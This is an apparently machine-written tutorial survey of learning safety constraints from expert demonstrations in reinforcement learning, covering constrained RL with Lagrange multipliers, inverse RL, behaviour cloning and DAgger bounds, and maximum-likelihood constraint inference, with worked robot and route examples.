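# Learning Safety Constraints from Expert Demonstrations for Reinforcement Learning

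## Rewards, costs and constraints

Suppose a household robot is scored on how quickly it moves dishes from a table to the sink. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to favour those that score well. Its designers never told it not to break plates, because a human helper would not have needed telling. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use a similar kitchen example to point out that such a limit holds whatever the task, and that people find it hard to put into mathematics and easy to forget.

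The way people safely clear a table gives evidence of the limits they work within. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such limits from recordings of careful behaviour, so that a new agent can learn the task without having to discover them by breaking dishes. It combines two older methods. Constrained reinforcement learning finds the best behaviour within limits that are already specified, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour.

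Writing down the limits is often the difficult part. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a highway, where the safe gap between cars shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather. Most drivers adjust the gap without being able to state the rule. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) notes more generally that in many settings the constraints are part of experts' skill, and the experts cannot express them.

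### States, actions and policies

At each moment the robot is in some state s (where its arm is, what it is holding, where the plates are) and takes an action a. This leads to a new state, possibly with some randomness. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each available action. The reward r(s, a) is a number that scores how well one step serves the task.

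To compare whole policies, let f be any score that attaches a number to a state and an action. Run the policy from start to finish, add up f over the steps, and average over many runs:

J(π, f) = E[ f(s₀, a₀) + f(s₁, a₁) + … + f(s_T, a_T) ]

E is the average over runs under π, and T is the last step. Many papers also shrink the later terms by a discount factor slightly below 1, which doesn't affect the reasoning below. Leaving f open lets one formula measure different things. For example, J(π, r) is the expected total reward, while if f counts broken plates, a policy that breaks one plate in every twenty dinners has J(π, f) = 0.05.

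### Costs and budgets

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises J(π, r) and stops there. The designers could subtract something from the reward for each breakage, but then a fast enough robot can pay for its breakages with the seconds it saves. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps separate accounts. A second function, the cost c(s, a), scores how far a step offends against a safety limit, and a budget δ fixes the total cost that the constraint allows. The problem becomes:

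maximise J(π, r) over all policies π with J(π, c) ≤ δ

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with an added cost and a budget for that cost. Its feasible policies are those that stay within the budget. A task can have several costs, each with its own budget.

The strictness of the limit depends on the budget δ. Liu and colleagues call a constraint hard when the budget equals the lowest cost any run could have, which most work sets at zero. Costs in their set-up are never negative, so the average can be zero only if runs with a positive cost have zero probability. With any larger budget the constraint is soft, and individual runs may exceed the budget as long as the average does not. For example, a budget of 0.05 broken plates per dinner allows one broken plate every twenty dinners, but it also allows twenty broken plates at one dinner in every four hundred.

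Limiting an average is questionable when a single bad run would be a catastrophe. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to write a safety constraint, including one that caps the probability that anything goes wrong during a run. The chance of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the average number of unsafe steps, so a tight enough limit on the average also caps the chance. But a low chance of an accident does not guarantee an equally low average. For example, a robot that drops a stack of twenty plates at one dinner in a hundred has a one percent chance of an accident at each dinner, but breaks 0.2 plates per dinner on average.

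Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still present the average-cost version as the standard formulation, but note that many robot requirements, such as a ceiling on the probability of a collision, are not equivalent to it. They extended their training method to cover both and ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use an even stricter version, in which the cost must stay within its limit at every step with probability one. A soft limit is surely good enough for avoiding chipped crockery, but not for protecting a child standing next to the robot.

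### The price of a constraint

For example, a delivery robot might have two routes. The fast one earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 1, perhaps because it cuts through a crowded corridor. The slow one earns a reward of 6 and has a cost of 0. The cost budget is 0.25 per trip.

If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its average cost is p and its average reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p. The budget caps p at 0.25, so the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time and gets an average reward of 7. Always taking the slow route would also stay within the budget, but the average reward would be only 6.

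Most algorithms reach this answer by a detour. They put a price λ on each unit of cost and let the agent maximise

J(π, r) − λ (J(π, c) − δ)

with no separate limit. The price is the Lagrange multiplier. At price λ the fast route is worth 10 − λ and the slow one is still worth 6, so below a price of 4 the robot always goes fast, above 4 it always goes slow, and at exactly 4 the routes tie. Four is also the rate at which budget converts into reward: raising the budget from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the best average reward from 7 to 7.04.

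The algorithm that Kim and colleagues describe adjusts λ during training, so nobody has to guess it beforehand. Starting with λ at zero, it trains a policy on the score r − λc, measures the policy's cost, and changes λ by a step proportional to J(π, c) − δ, never letting it fall below zero. λ therefore rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls when it stays under. With a step size of 1 in the two-route example, the robot takes the fast route in each of the first six rounds, exceeding the budget by 0.75 each time, which raises λ to 4.5. It then switches to the slow route, which is 0.25 under budget each round, until λ has fallen enough for the fast route to score higher again. From then on, it takes the fast route in one round out of four.

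The procedure returns an even mixture of all the policies it trained, instead of the last one, because no single round produces the right policy. The mixture approaches the right policy once there are enough rounds that the early ones have little effect on it.

The difficulty in this small example is general. Once the penalty weight is fixed, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal deterministic policy. Szepesvári (2020) concludes in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that if the constrained problem requires randomness, infinitely many policies tie at the correct penalty weight, and a policy picked from among them may not solve the original problem. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proves that with a single constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state,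 provided the process is finite and every deterministic stationary policy leads the agent into a single recurring set of states.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same gap in a patrol task with two requirements. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. It can go from the base to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. An agent that flips a fair coin at every step spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal. But an agent that always makes the same choice at the base never visits one of the regions, and no fixed weighting of the three rewards can ensure that the agent learns a policy that meets both requirements.

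With a budget of 0, only the slow route remains and the robot earns 6. The multiplier in the loop can then rise or stay the same but never fall, because no round can have a cost below zero. With a budget of 1 or more, the robot can take the fast route, so the limit does not bind and the multiplier is 0. Zhang and colleagues build into their inference method the general rule that a limit's multiplier is zero wherever the limit does not bind. This is a problem for learning limits from experts, because a limit that never reduced the expert's reward leaves no trace in what the expert did.

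### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an expert's demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the main difficulty, which is that too many rewards explain the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, and doubling all rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal. A driver who always takes the faster of two routes might value them at 10 and 6, at 1,000 and 6, or at 7 and 6.9, and observing more trips wouldn't show which values are right if the driver always makes the same choice.

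An influential response came from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each path by features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and take the reward to be a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over paths would match the expert's average features. Their method chooses the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that shows no preference beyond what the match requires. That distribution has a simple form:

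P(ξ) = exp(r(ξ)) / Z

Here ξ is a path, r(ξ) is its total reward, and Z is the sum of exp(r) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. With rewards of 10 and 6, the fast route is e⁴, or roughly 55, times as likely as the slow one. The model therefore allows for good but imperfect experts, who in this example still take the slow route on 1.8 percent of trips. Fitting the model means adjusting the weights until its expected features match those in the recordings.

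Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver had taken, against 72.4 percent for a rule that picks the quickest route. The formula is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. When chance affects outcomes, the 2008 version uses an approximation, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) counts among the method's main theoretical drawbacks. A later version based on causal entropy addresses this.

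The exponential form removes some of the ambiguity. Doubling the routes' rewards to 20 and 12 would make the expert almost never take the slow one, so the frequency of an expert's lapses provides information about the scale of the rewards. Adding 5 to both rewards still changes nothing, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and denominator and cancels. In longer tasks, less obvious changes to the reward can also leave behaviour unchanged, because a bonus for entering a state can cancel against a penalty for leaving it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards lead to a given policy in models of this kind. Recovering the reward up to a constant requires demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

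### The missing constraint

Suppose an expert makes twenty recorded trips and takes the slow route every time. Under the rewards of 10 and 6, each such trip has a probability of 1.8 percent, so twenty in a row are practically impossible. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would revise the reward to explain them. But the designers of a delivery robot usually know the task reward because they wrote it, and if they hold it fixed, the explanation must be a constraint on the expert's routes. Forbidding the fast route raises the probability of the slow one to 1.

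Inverse constrained reinforcement learning starts with the task reward r and demonstrations from an expert with policy π_E. It finds the cost c that the expert kept within a budget δ, then trains a new agent by constrained reinforcement learning under that cost. The learned cost should satisfy J(π_E, c) ≤ δ, while policies that earn more reward than the expert should exceed δ. As Kim and colleagues explain, a behaviour is probably forbidden if a pure reward-maximiser would do it and the expert did not.

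Holding the reward fixed makes the problem manageable. When both the reward and the constraint are unknown, various combinations of the two can account for the same demonstrations, as Liu and colleagues explain. But it is a strong assumption that the known reward captures everything the expert cares about apart from the constraint. If the expert avoided the corridor because the floor there is hard on the knees, a method given only the delivery reward will infer that the corridor is forbidden. Even with the right reward, several constraints usually fit the same demonstrations, because constraints that differ only in states the expert never visited are equally consistent with what the expert did.

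## What trial and error, imitation and a learned constraint each provide

Inferring a constraint takes demonstrations, computing time and some trust in the result. Whether a designer should do it depends on what it adds over the alternatives, which are to let the agent find the dangers itself, to copy the expert outright, or to train on the expert's records with the task reward alone.

### Finding a danger by meeting it

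Tabula rasa reinforcement learning starts with no knowledge of the task or its dangers, so the agent learns that an action is harmful when harm follows. Suppose a robot carries trays past a door, and on 1 pass in 100 someone opens the door and the robot hits them. The chance of n passes without a collision is 0.99ⁿ, so the robot needs 299 passes to have a 95 percent chance of at least one collision. Over those passes, it would average about three collisions.

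A rarer hazard takes longer to find but does as much harm in the process. At a collision rate of 1 in 10,000 passes, the robot needs 29,956 passes, and the expected number of collisions is again about three. An agent that abandons the route after its first collision causes only one, but it can't tell from a single event whether the door is dangerous or whether it had bad luck at a fairly safe one.

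Telling the agent the cost of every step helps make the final policy safe, but does much less to make the agent safe during training. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) measured both on a benchmark of eight simulated tasks, such as steering around hazards or making a humanoid walk below a speed limit. The simulator reports costs, and a policy counts as safe if its cost per episode (one run of the task) stays below 25. Each algorithm trained for 500 million steps. For the humanoid, which acts every 0.015 seconds, that is about 87 days of continuous movement.

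Across the eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, an algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier ended up safe in 23 of 24 cases, against 3 of 24 for one that ignored costs. Constrained algorithms were less safe during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four of them on the easiest level. On the humanoid speed task, all four finished within the budget, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. The worst exceeded it by an average of more than 25 per episode over the whole of training, which is more than the budget itself. On two navigation tasks, all four noticeably exceeded the budget because the agent had to discover which behaviours were unsafe before it could avoid them.

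Some of the overshoot comes from the multiplier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out that it reacts late because it is in effect a running total of past violations. In the example of the delivery robot with two routes, the robot exceeded its budget six rounds in a row before the multiplier was high enough to change its route. Their correction, borrowed from control engineering, cuts violations by up to 74 percent on standard tasks, but it also allows a margin of violation early in training and shrinks that margin over time.

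Agents can learn by trial and error in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody. This works well if the designers can specify what counts as a crash. The CRAX simulator, for example, computes each cost from a formula its designers wrote. A simulator can't detect that an agent is too close to a child if nobody can specify how close is too close.

Other methods do stay safe while learning, by starting with more knowledge. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, begin with a cautious policy that already keeps to the budget. Before each action, their agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. They prove that this method satisfies the constraint in every training episode with high probability, under assumptions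 that include a well-calibrated model of the environment.

In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), an agent on a map of Martian terrain certified 1,979 states as safe and committed no violations, while an older method certified 674 and committed one. So learning by trial and error doesn't have to be dangerous, but the agent needs something to keep it safe while it learns. The method of Wendl and colleagues needs both a cost signal and a policy that is already safe. Such a policy might be learned from records of how careful people act.

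### What a recording carries

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Behaviour cloning, its simplest form, fits a policy that maximises the probability of the expert's recorded actions in the states where the expert took them. Nobody has to write down a reward or a cost, and the agent causes no damage during training because it doesn't explore.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup. People who wash dishes grip it correctly without knowing the force in newtons, and the demonstration data contains the right force even if no one thought of it as a safety matter. The survey also notes that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not.

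Problems begin when the clone makes a mistake. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits, and let εₜ be the same probability at step t alone. Until its first mistake, the clone visits only states that the expert would also have visited, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ.

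After that, the clone may be somewhere that no recording covers. In the worst case it never finds its way back, and pays 1 more than the expert on every remaining step. There are T − t + 1 of these, counting the current one. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could happen gives

J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) ≤ ε₁T + ε₂(T − 1) + … + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T²ε

because the average of the εₜ is ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed this quadratic growth. With an error rate of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps, the bound comes to 100. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the first sum is closer to 50, which is easy to make sense of: about one run in ten contains a mistake, and a mistake spoils half the run on average. If c counts unsafe steps, a policy that agrees with the expert 99.99 percent of the time could still spend around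 5 percent of its time in danger.

### Corrections from the expert

The usual remedy is to collect data in states where the clone goes wrong. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It runs the current policy, has the expert label each state the policy reached with the right action, adds these labeled states to the data, retrains the policy, and repeats.

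In their bound, the error rate ε is now an average over the states that the learner itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner acts for the first t steps of a run and the expert does the rest, letting the learner act for one more step adds at most u times its chance of a mistake at that step. Going from no learner steps to all T therefore adds at most uTε. With u = 1 and an error rate of 0.0001 on the learner's own states, the excess is at most 0.1 instead of 100.

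This thousandfold gap depends on u, which is small if the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps. If not, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back up to 100. For example, no expert can recover once a robot has rolled off the top of a staircase. The guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible accidents, which are the most important ones for a safety constraint to prevent.

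Collecting the corrections also means letting a half-trained policy act. Ross and colleagues let the expert keep control part of the time at first, because the early policies may make many more mistakes. But according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constantly switching between the policy's actions and the person's makes the system oscillate and makes it hard for the person to give useful corrections. One variant lets the person decide when to take over.

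Later theory made the contrast between cloning and correction less clear. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, being able to query the expert does not improve on cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that when the expert is deterministic, the bound on the clone's shortfall for a given number of recordings grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. This holds if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, the policy class contains the expert, and training maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, they found that the clone's shortfall, with rewards scaled to the length of the task, did not grow as the task got longer.

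Results for robots are worse, because robots choose forces and angles from a continuous range and a clone can't match the expert's choices exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed problems in which the clone's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even though the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a small disturbance die away, and both expert and clone are smooth and deterministic. The result applies to every algorithm that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from expert data alone, including offline reinforcement learning.

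Two techniques already popular in robotics reduced the damage in their simulations. One is to predict several actions at a time and carry them all out before observing again. The other is to use a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Sufficiently varied expert data also helps. These bounds all describe worst cases, so they don't predict how a particular robot will perform. But they mean that a low error on recorded data is poor evidence of safety, and that someone has to run the policy to find out whether it is safe.

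### Beyond the expert and beyond the task

Even a clone without errors is limited by the expert it copies, because its training aims only to make π equal π_E and doesn't use the task reward. If a courier always takes a route worth 6, the clone will too, even if another permitted route is worth 8. A clone can do slightly better than an expert whose mistakes are scattered, because choosing the expert's most common action in each state leaves out the rare mistakes, but it can't correct the habitual ones.

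Imitation also needs new recordings for each new task. Recordings of people clearing a table don't show how to load an oven, although the rule against breaking plates applies to both. Liu and colleagues add that a cloned policy is hard to transfer to an environment with different dynamics. A heavier robot, for instance, needs more room to stop, but the recordings don't show that it should brake earlier.

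Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recordings that include rewards. It can outperform the behaviour in its data because it can favour the actions that earned the most. Without cost labels, this preference can also make it unsafe. In the delivery robot example, an expert who keeps average cost within the budget of 0.25 takes the fast route on a quarter of trips and averages a reward of 7. The log records routes and rewards but not costs. An offline learner has many examples of both routes and takes the fast one every time. Each trip looks like one the expert made, but the learner's average reward rises to 10 and its average cost to 1, four times the budget.

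The outlook is better under a hard constraint. If every state-action pair in the expert's log had zero cost, a learner that kept strictly to those pairs would also have zero cost. But a neural network keeps to them only approximately, and if the expert ever made an unsafe choice, the log contains that action with no label and perhaps a high reward. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) concludes that offline reinforcement learning can't ensure safety without either the constraint function or labels on the violations.

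### Imitating only the safety

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth propose that an agent learn the limits from an expert and the task by reinforcement. Their approach is meant for organisations that want to replace a control system that is safe but not very good. In power networks, for example, automatic controllers and careful human operators share the decisions, and some of the rules they follow may exist only in what the operators do. A policy that imitated them would run the network no better than they do. With a constraint learned from their logs, designers could train a new policy to run the network better within the same limits, and could reuse the constraint for other tasks.

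Constraint inference normally assumes that the expert earned as much reward as the constraint allowed, but the old controller is being replaced because it didn't. Suppose the controller never switches a certain line because its software predates an upgrade that made the switch safe. The expert always avoided this action even though it would have earned more reward, so the method infers that it is forbidden. The learned constraint is then over-cautious, because it forbids safe behaviour that no expert happened to show. A worse controller leaves more room for improvement, but more of the controller's habits will be wrongly inferred as constraints. When Hugessen and colleagues tested their method on flawed data, the flaws were unsafe runs, so the tests provide little evidence about experts who were safe but inefficient.

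In the standard procedure, inferring a constraint still involves trial and error. An agent practises in the environment while the constraint is incomplete, and may enter a forbidden region before the inference rules it out. The agent therefore needs a simulator, though newer methods avoid this by inferring constraints from fixed datasets. However, the simulator no longer needs a formula for the cost, and later agents can start with the finished constraint.

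Papadopoulos and Vouros's SafeQIL algorithm learns a safe policy from demonstrations and known rewards, but doesn't try to recover the constraint. It estimates how safe a state is even if the state doesn't appear in the demonstrations. This may be enough for a single task, but it provides no separate constraint to reuse in another.

### Planning for the worst reward

An older proposal does without a single explanation of the expert's behaviour. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as the type of terrain, with unknown weights between −1 and 1. They keep every weighting w under which the expert comes within a fixed margin of the best possible total. Calling this set W, the agent solves

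maximise over π the smallest value of J(π, r_w) for any w in W

In the paper's example, an expert takes the top one of two routes. Under one weighting, the top route earns 100 and the bottom route 90. Under another, the top route earns 70 and the bottom route still earns 90. With a margin of 25, the expert's choice is consistent with both weightings, since it falls only 20 short under the second. The top route might therefore be worth as little as 70, so the agent takes the bottom route, which is worth 90 either way. An imitator would follow the expert and take the top route.

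This caution extends to things the expert never met. Huang and colleagues trained an agent with an expert policy from a 10 by 10 grid with four types of terrain, then put it on a 50 by 50 grid with a fifth type. The expert's behaviour did not determine the weight of the new terrain, so in the worst case the terrain was bad, and the agent went around it. In a second experiment, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, on a track with a blue block and a yellow block whose effects it did not know. When it learned from one expert, who had kept away from the blue block and never met the yellow one, the agent avoided both. When it also learned from a second expert, who had moved freely towards the yellow block, it ranged further in that direction.

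The guarantee covers only dangers that the features describe. If wet and dry floors have the same features, the agent can't avoid the wet ones. It will also avoid any new terrain, harmless or not, when the expert's behaviour doesn't determine that terrain's weight. Since a single score covers both the task and its dangers, the pessimism applies to both. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning holds the task reward fixed and leaves only the cost uncertain, which gives the agent more freedom to do the task well, provided the designers specified the reward correctly.

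### When to use which

A hand-written constraint is the best choice wherever people can state the limit and sensors can measure it. The limits in CRAX are all like this: a maximum speed, a maximum height, a boundary, and a foot that has to stay off the floor. A hand-written formula sets an exact limit and can cover dangers that no expert met. Demonstrations don't reveal limits that never affected what the expert did, so designers should write constraints for the gravest dangers they can think of, even if they learn the rest.

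Plain imitation is enough for a single task that experts already do well enough, if mistakes are easy to undo or an expert can stand by to correct them. It is also the natural choice when nobody can write down the task reward, because inferring constraints usually requires knowing that reward.

Learning a constraint makes sense when experts can't state the limit, the designers know the reward, and the new agent has to outperform the experts or take on tasks they never demonstrated. The experts should have been fairly good at their task, and the agent needs somewhere to practise without causing harm. A power company with years of logs and a good simulator may well qualify, as long as its old controller's performance was not too far from the best the limits allowed. A robot that only has to load the dishwasher the way its owner does can copy the owner instead.

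## Inferring forbidden states when the environment is known

Inferring a constraint is easiest when the designers know every state, every action, where each action leads, and the task reward, and lack only the list of states that the expert had to avoid. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the prohibitions that would make the recorded behaviour most probable. This reasoning is simple enough to work through by hand, and methods for larger problems build on it.

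### Four paths and two suspect cells

The method starts from a nominal model, which is the environment without the unknown constraint. For example, a general model of driving might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², while a particular car on a particular road stays below 100 km/h and 4 m/s². The method tries to recover these tighter limits from recordings of the car. It also needs a reward and a set of demonstrations that all respect the constraint.

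Suppose the nominal model allows four paths to a goal, with rewards of −2, −3, −4 and −8. The first path passes through cell X and the last through cell W. Ten demonstrations use only the second and third paths. In the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, each path has probability exp(reward) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all allowed paths. Forbidding a cell removes its path from this sum, which makes the other paths more likely.

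| Path | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability, nothing forbidden | Probability, X forbidden | Probability, X and W forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (through X) | −2 | 0.1353 | 0.664 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | −3 | 0.0498 | 0.244 | 0.727 | 0.731 |
| Third | −4 | 0.0183 | 0.090 | 0.268 | 0.269 |
| Last (through W) | −8 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Z | | | 0.2038 | 0.0684 | 0.0681 |

Let C be a set of forbidden cells, and Z(C) the sum over the paths that C still allows. If C rules out any demonstrated path, the demonstrations have probability zero. Otherwise, the probability of N independent demonstrations is

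P(demonstrations | C) = exp(total reward of the demonstrations) / Z(C)ᴺ

The numerator is the same for every C, so the most likely constraint is the one with the smallest Z(C). Forbidding paths that previously had total probability m multiplies Z by 1 − m, and so the likelihood of the data by 1/(1 − m)ᴺ. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability from paths no expert took.

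For X, m is 0.664, and the likelihood grows by a factor of 2.98¹⁰, or about 55,000. If X had been allowed, the chance that all ten trips would avoid the first path would have been about 1 in 55,000. Forbidding W as well removes 0.0049 of the remaining probability and multiplies the likelihood by only 1.05, because the path through W is so poor that ten trips would probably have avoided it anyway.

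The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably experts choose the better path. If we model less reliable experts by halving all four rewards, the factor for X falls to about 900.

### Adding one constraint at a time

Maximizing likelihood alone would not stop at X, because forbidding W still raises the likelihood slightly. Scobee and Sastry point out that a search over all possible sets of state-action pairs would always end by forbidding everything absent from the demonstrations, the most over-cautious constraint possible. The usual remedy is to look for the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour, which Liu and colleagues describe as the minimum number of state-action pairs critical for explaining what the expert did.

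Checking every combination is hopeless even in small environments. A 9 by 9 grid has 81 cells, and therefore about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible sets of forbidden cells. Scobee and Sastry instead use a greedy algorithm whose candidates are single states, single actions and single features (properties such as a type of terrain):

1. Compute how likely each path is under the constraints found so far, starting with none.
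2. For each candidate that appears in no demonstration, find the total probability of the paths that contain it.
3. Take the candidate with the largest total. If forbidding it would improve the fit by no more than a set threshold, stop. Otherwise, add it to the constraints and return to the first step.

The second step takes one sweep forward through time and doesn't require a list of paths. The sweep tracks the share of paths that have already met each candidate, counting a path once even if it passes through the same cell twice. Recomputing the probabilities after each addition matters because two cells may lie on the same path, and once one is forbidden, forbidding the other gains nothing for that path. After two additions, the algorithm has removed at least 75 percent of the probability that the best possible pair would remove. The guarantee is 70 percent for three additions and never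 falls below 63 percent.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the fit, that is, how far the predicted distribution of paths is from the recorded one. Adding a constraint lowers the divergence by log(1/(1 − m)), which is also the gain in log-likelihood per demonstration. The gain is 1.09 for X and 0.005 for W. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1, so a new constraint must remove more than 9.5 percent of the remaining probability. With that threshold, the procedure forbids X and then stops.

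The procedure measures the gain per demonstration, so the threshold need not change with the size of the dataset, but more data can't make up for a small gain. If 1,000 trips had all avoided W, forbidding it would multiply the likelihood by about 136, which is fairly strong evidence, and the procedure would still leave W out. The omission hardly matters for an agent with the same task as the experts, but the best path for a different task might go through W.

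### Tests on a grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated 9 by 9 grid. The agent had to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, could move in eight directions, and lost reward in proportion to the distance it travelled. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden cells. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

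They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten sets of simulated paths. Lower thresholds produced more false constraints, and more demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model's predictions could match the recordings very closely even when many of its constraints were false, so a close match is poor evidence that a constraint is correct.

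The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle. The researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square and learned the reward by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm then correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells as forbidden, because forbidding those already made the others unlikely to be visited. It also wrongly marked three free cells. A lower threshold might have found more of the obstacle, but at the risk of marking more free cells.

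The method cannot handle mistakes in the demonstrations. If one volunteer had stepped on a corner of the obstacle, the algorithm could never have marked that cell as forbidden, even if everyone else had avoided it.

### When actions have random outcomes

The formula for path probabilities can be badly misleading when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an expert can choose between a safe route with a reward of 5 and a gamble that gives 10 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0 on average, so a sensible expert takes the safe route. But the formula weights each path by exp(reward) times the probability of its outcome, which gives the gamble a weight of about 11,013 and the safe route about 148. The model therefore predicts that the expert will choose the gamble about 74 times as often as the safe route, as if the expert could control the outcome. When the expert avoids the gamble,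 the algorithm is likely to classify it as forbidden.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, replace the entropy of whole paths with causal entropy, in which each choice depends only on what has happened so far. They work backwards from the last step, computing a value Q for each action and a value V for each state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

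V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over the allowed actions

Here s′ is the next state, and the expert takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). In the example, Q is 5 for the safe route and 0 for the gamble, so the safe route is 148 times as likely. The most likely constraint is the one that most reduces V at the start, because V takes the place of log Z. A single backward sweep computes the reduction.

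If a robot sometimes slips at random, a complete ban on entering a state might rule out every action nearby. McPherson and colleagues therefore give each forbidden state x a limit ψ(x), and allow an action only if its chance of leading directly to x is at most ψ(x). A limit of 0 bans x completely, and a limit of 1 imposes no constraint. An expert who takes an action within the limit and slips into x has still respected the constraint.

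Lowering ψ(x) keeps the demonstrations at least as likely until it rules one of them out. The algorithm therefore sets ψ(x) to the highest risk of entering x that any expert took, or slightly higher if some neighbouring state would otherwise have no allowed action. This recovers the experts' tolerance for risk along with the forbidden states. But the limit applies to each step separately, so an agent that takes a 10 percent risk on each of ten steps has a 65 percent chance of at least one accident.

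McPherson and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 10 percent chance of going in a random wrong direction. The limit was 0.25 for every forbidden cell, so an agent could walk past one but not step towards it. The first five constraints the algorithm chose were correct. The sixth was a harmless cell at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, while some real constraints outside that area were still missing. The gains had dropped off after the fourth, so a stopping rule might have prevented the mistake.

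### Paths that beat the expert's

A related method came from inverse optimal control, the branch of control theory that infers a controller's objectives or limits from its behaviour. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) builds on the observation that if an expert takes the best path the limits allow, every better path must break a limit. Like Scobee and Sastry, Chou and colleagues need to know the objective and how the system moves. They must also know the limits on the controls and the start and goal of each task. Control engineers usually write the objective as a cost to minimise, which is the task reward with its sign reversed, not a safety cost.

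Their algorithm generates paths better than the expert's by hit-and-run sampling. It starts from one such path, picks a random direction in the space of possible paths, moves a random distance that still gives a better path, and repeats. It then divides the state space into cells and gives each a variable that is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Every cell on a demonstrated path must be 0, and every better path must pass through at least one cell whose variable is 1. Finding values that satisfy these conditions is an integer program, for which standard solvers exist.

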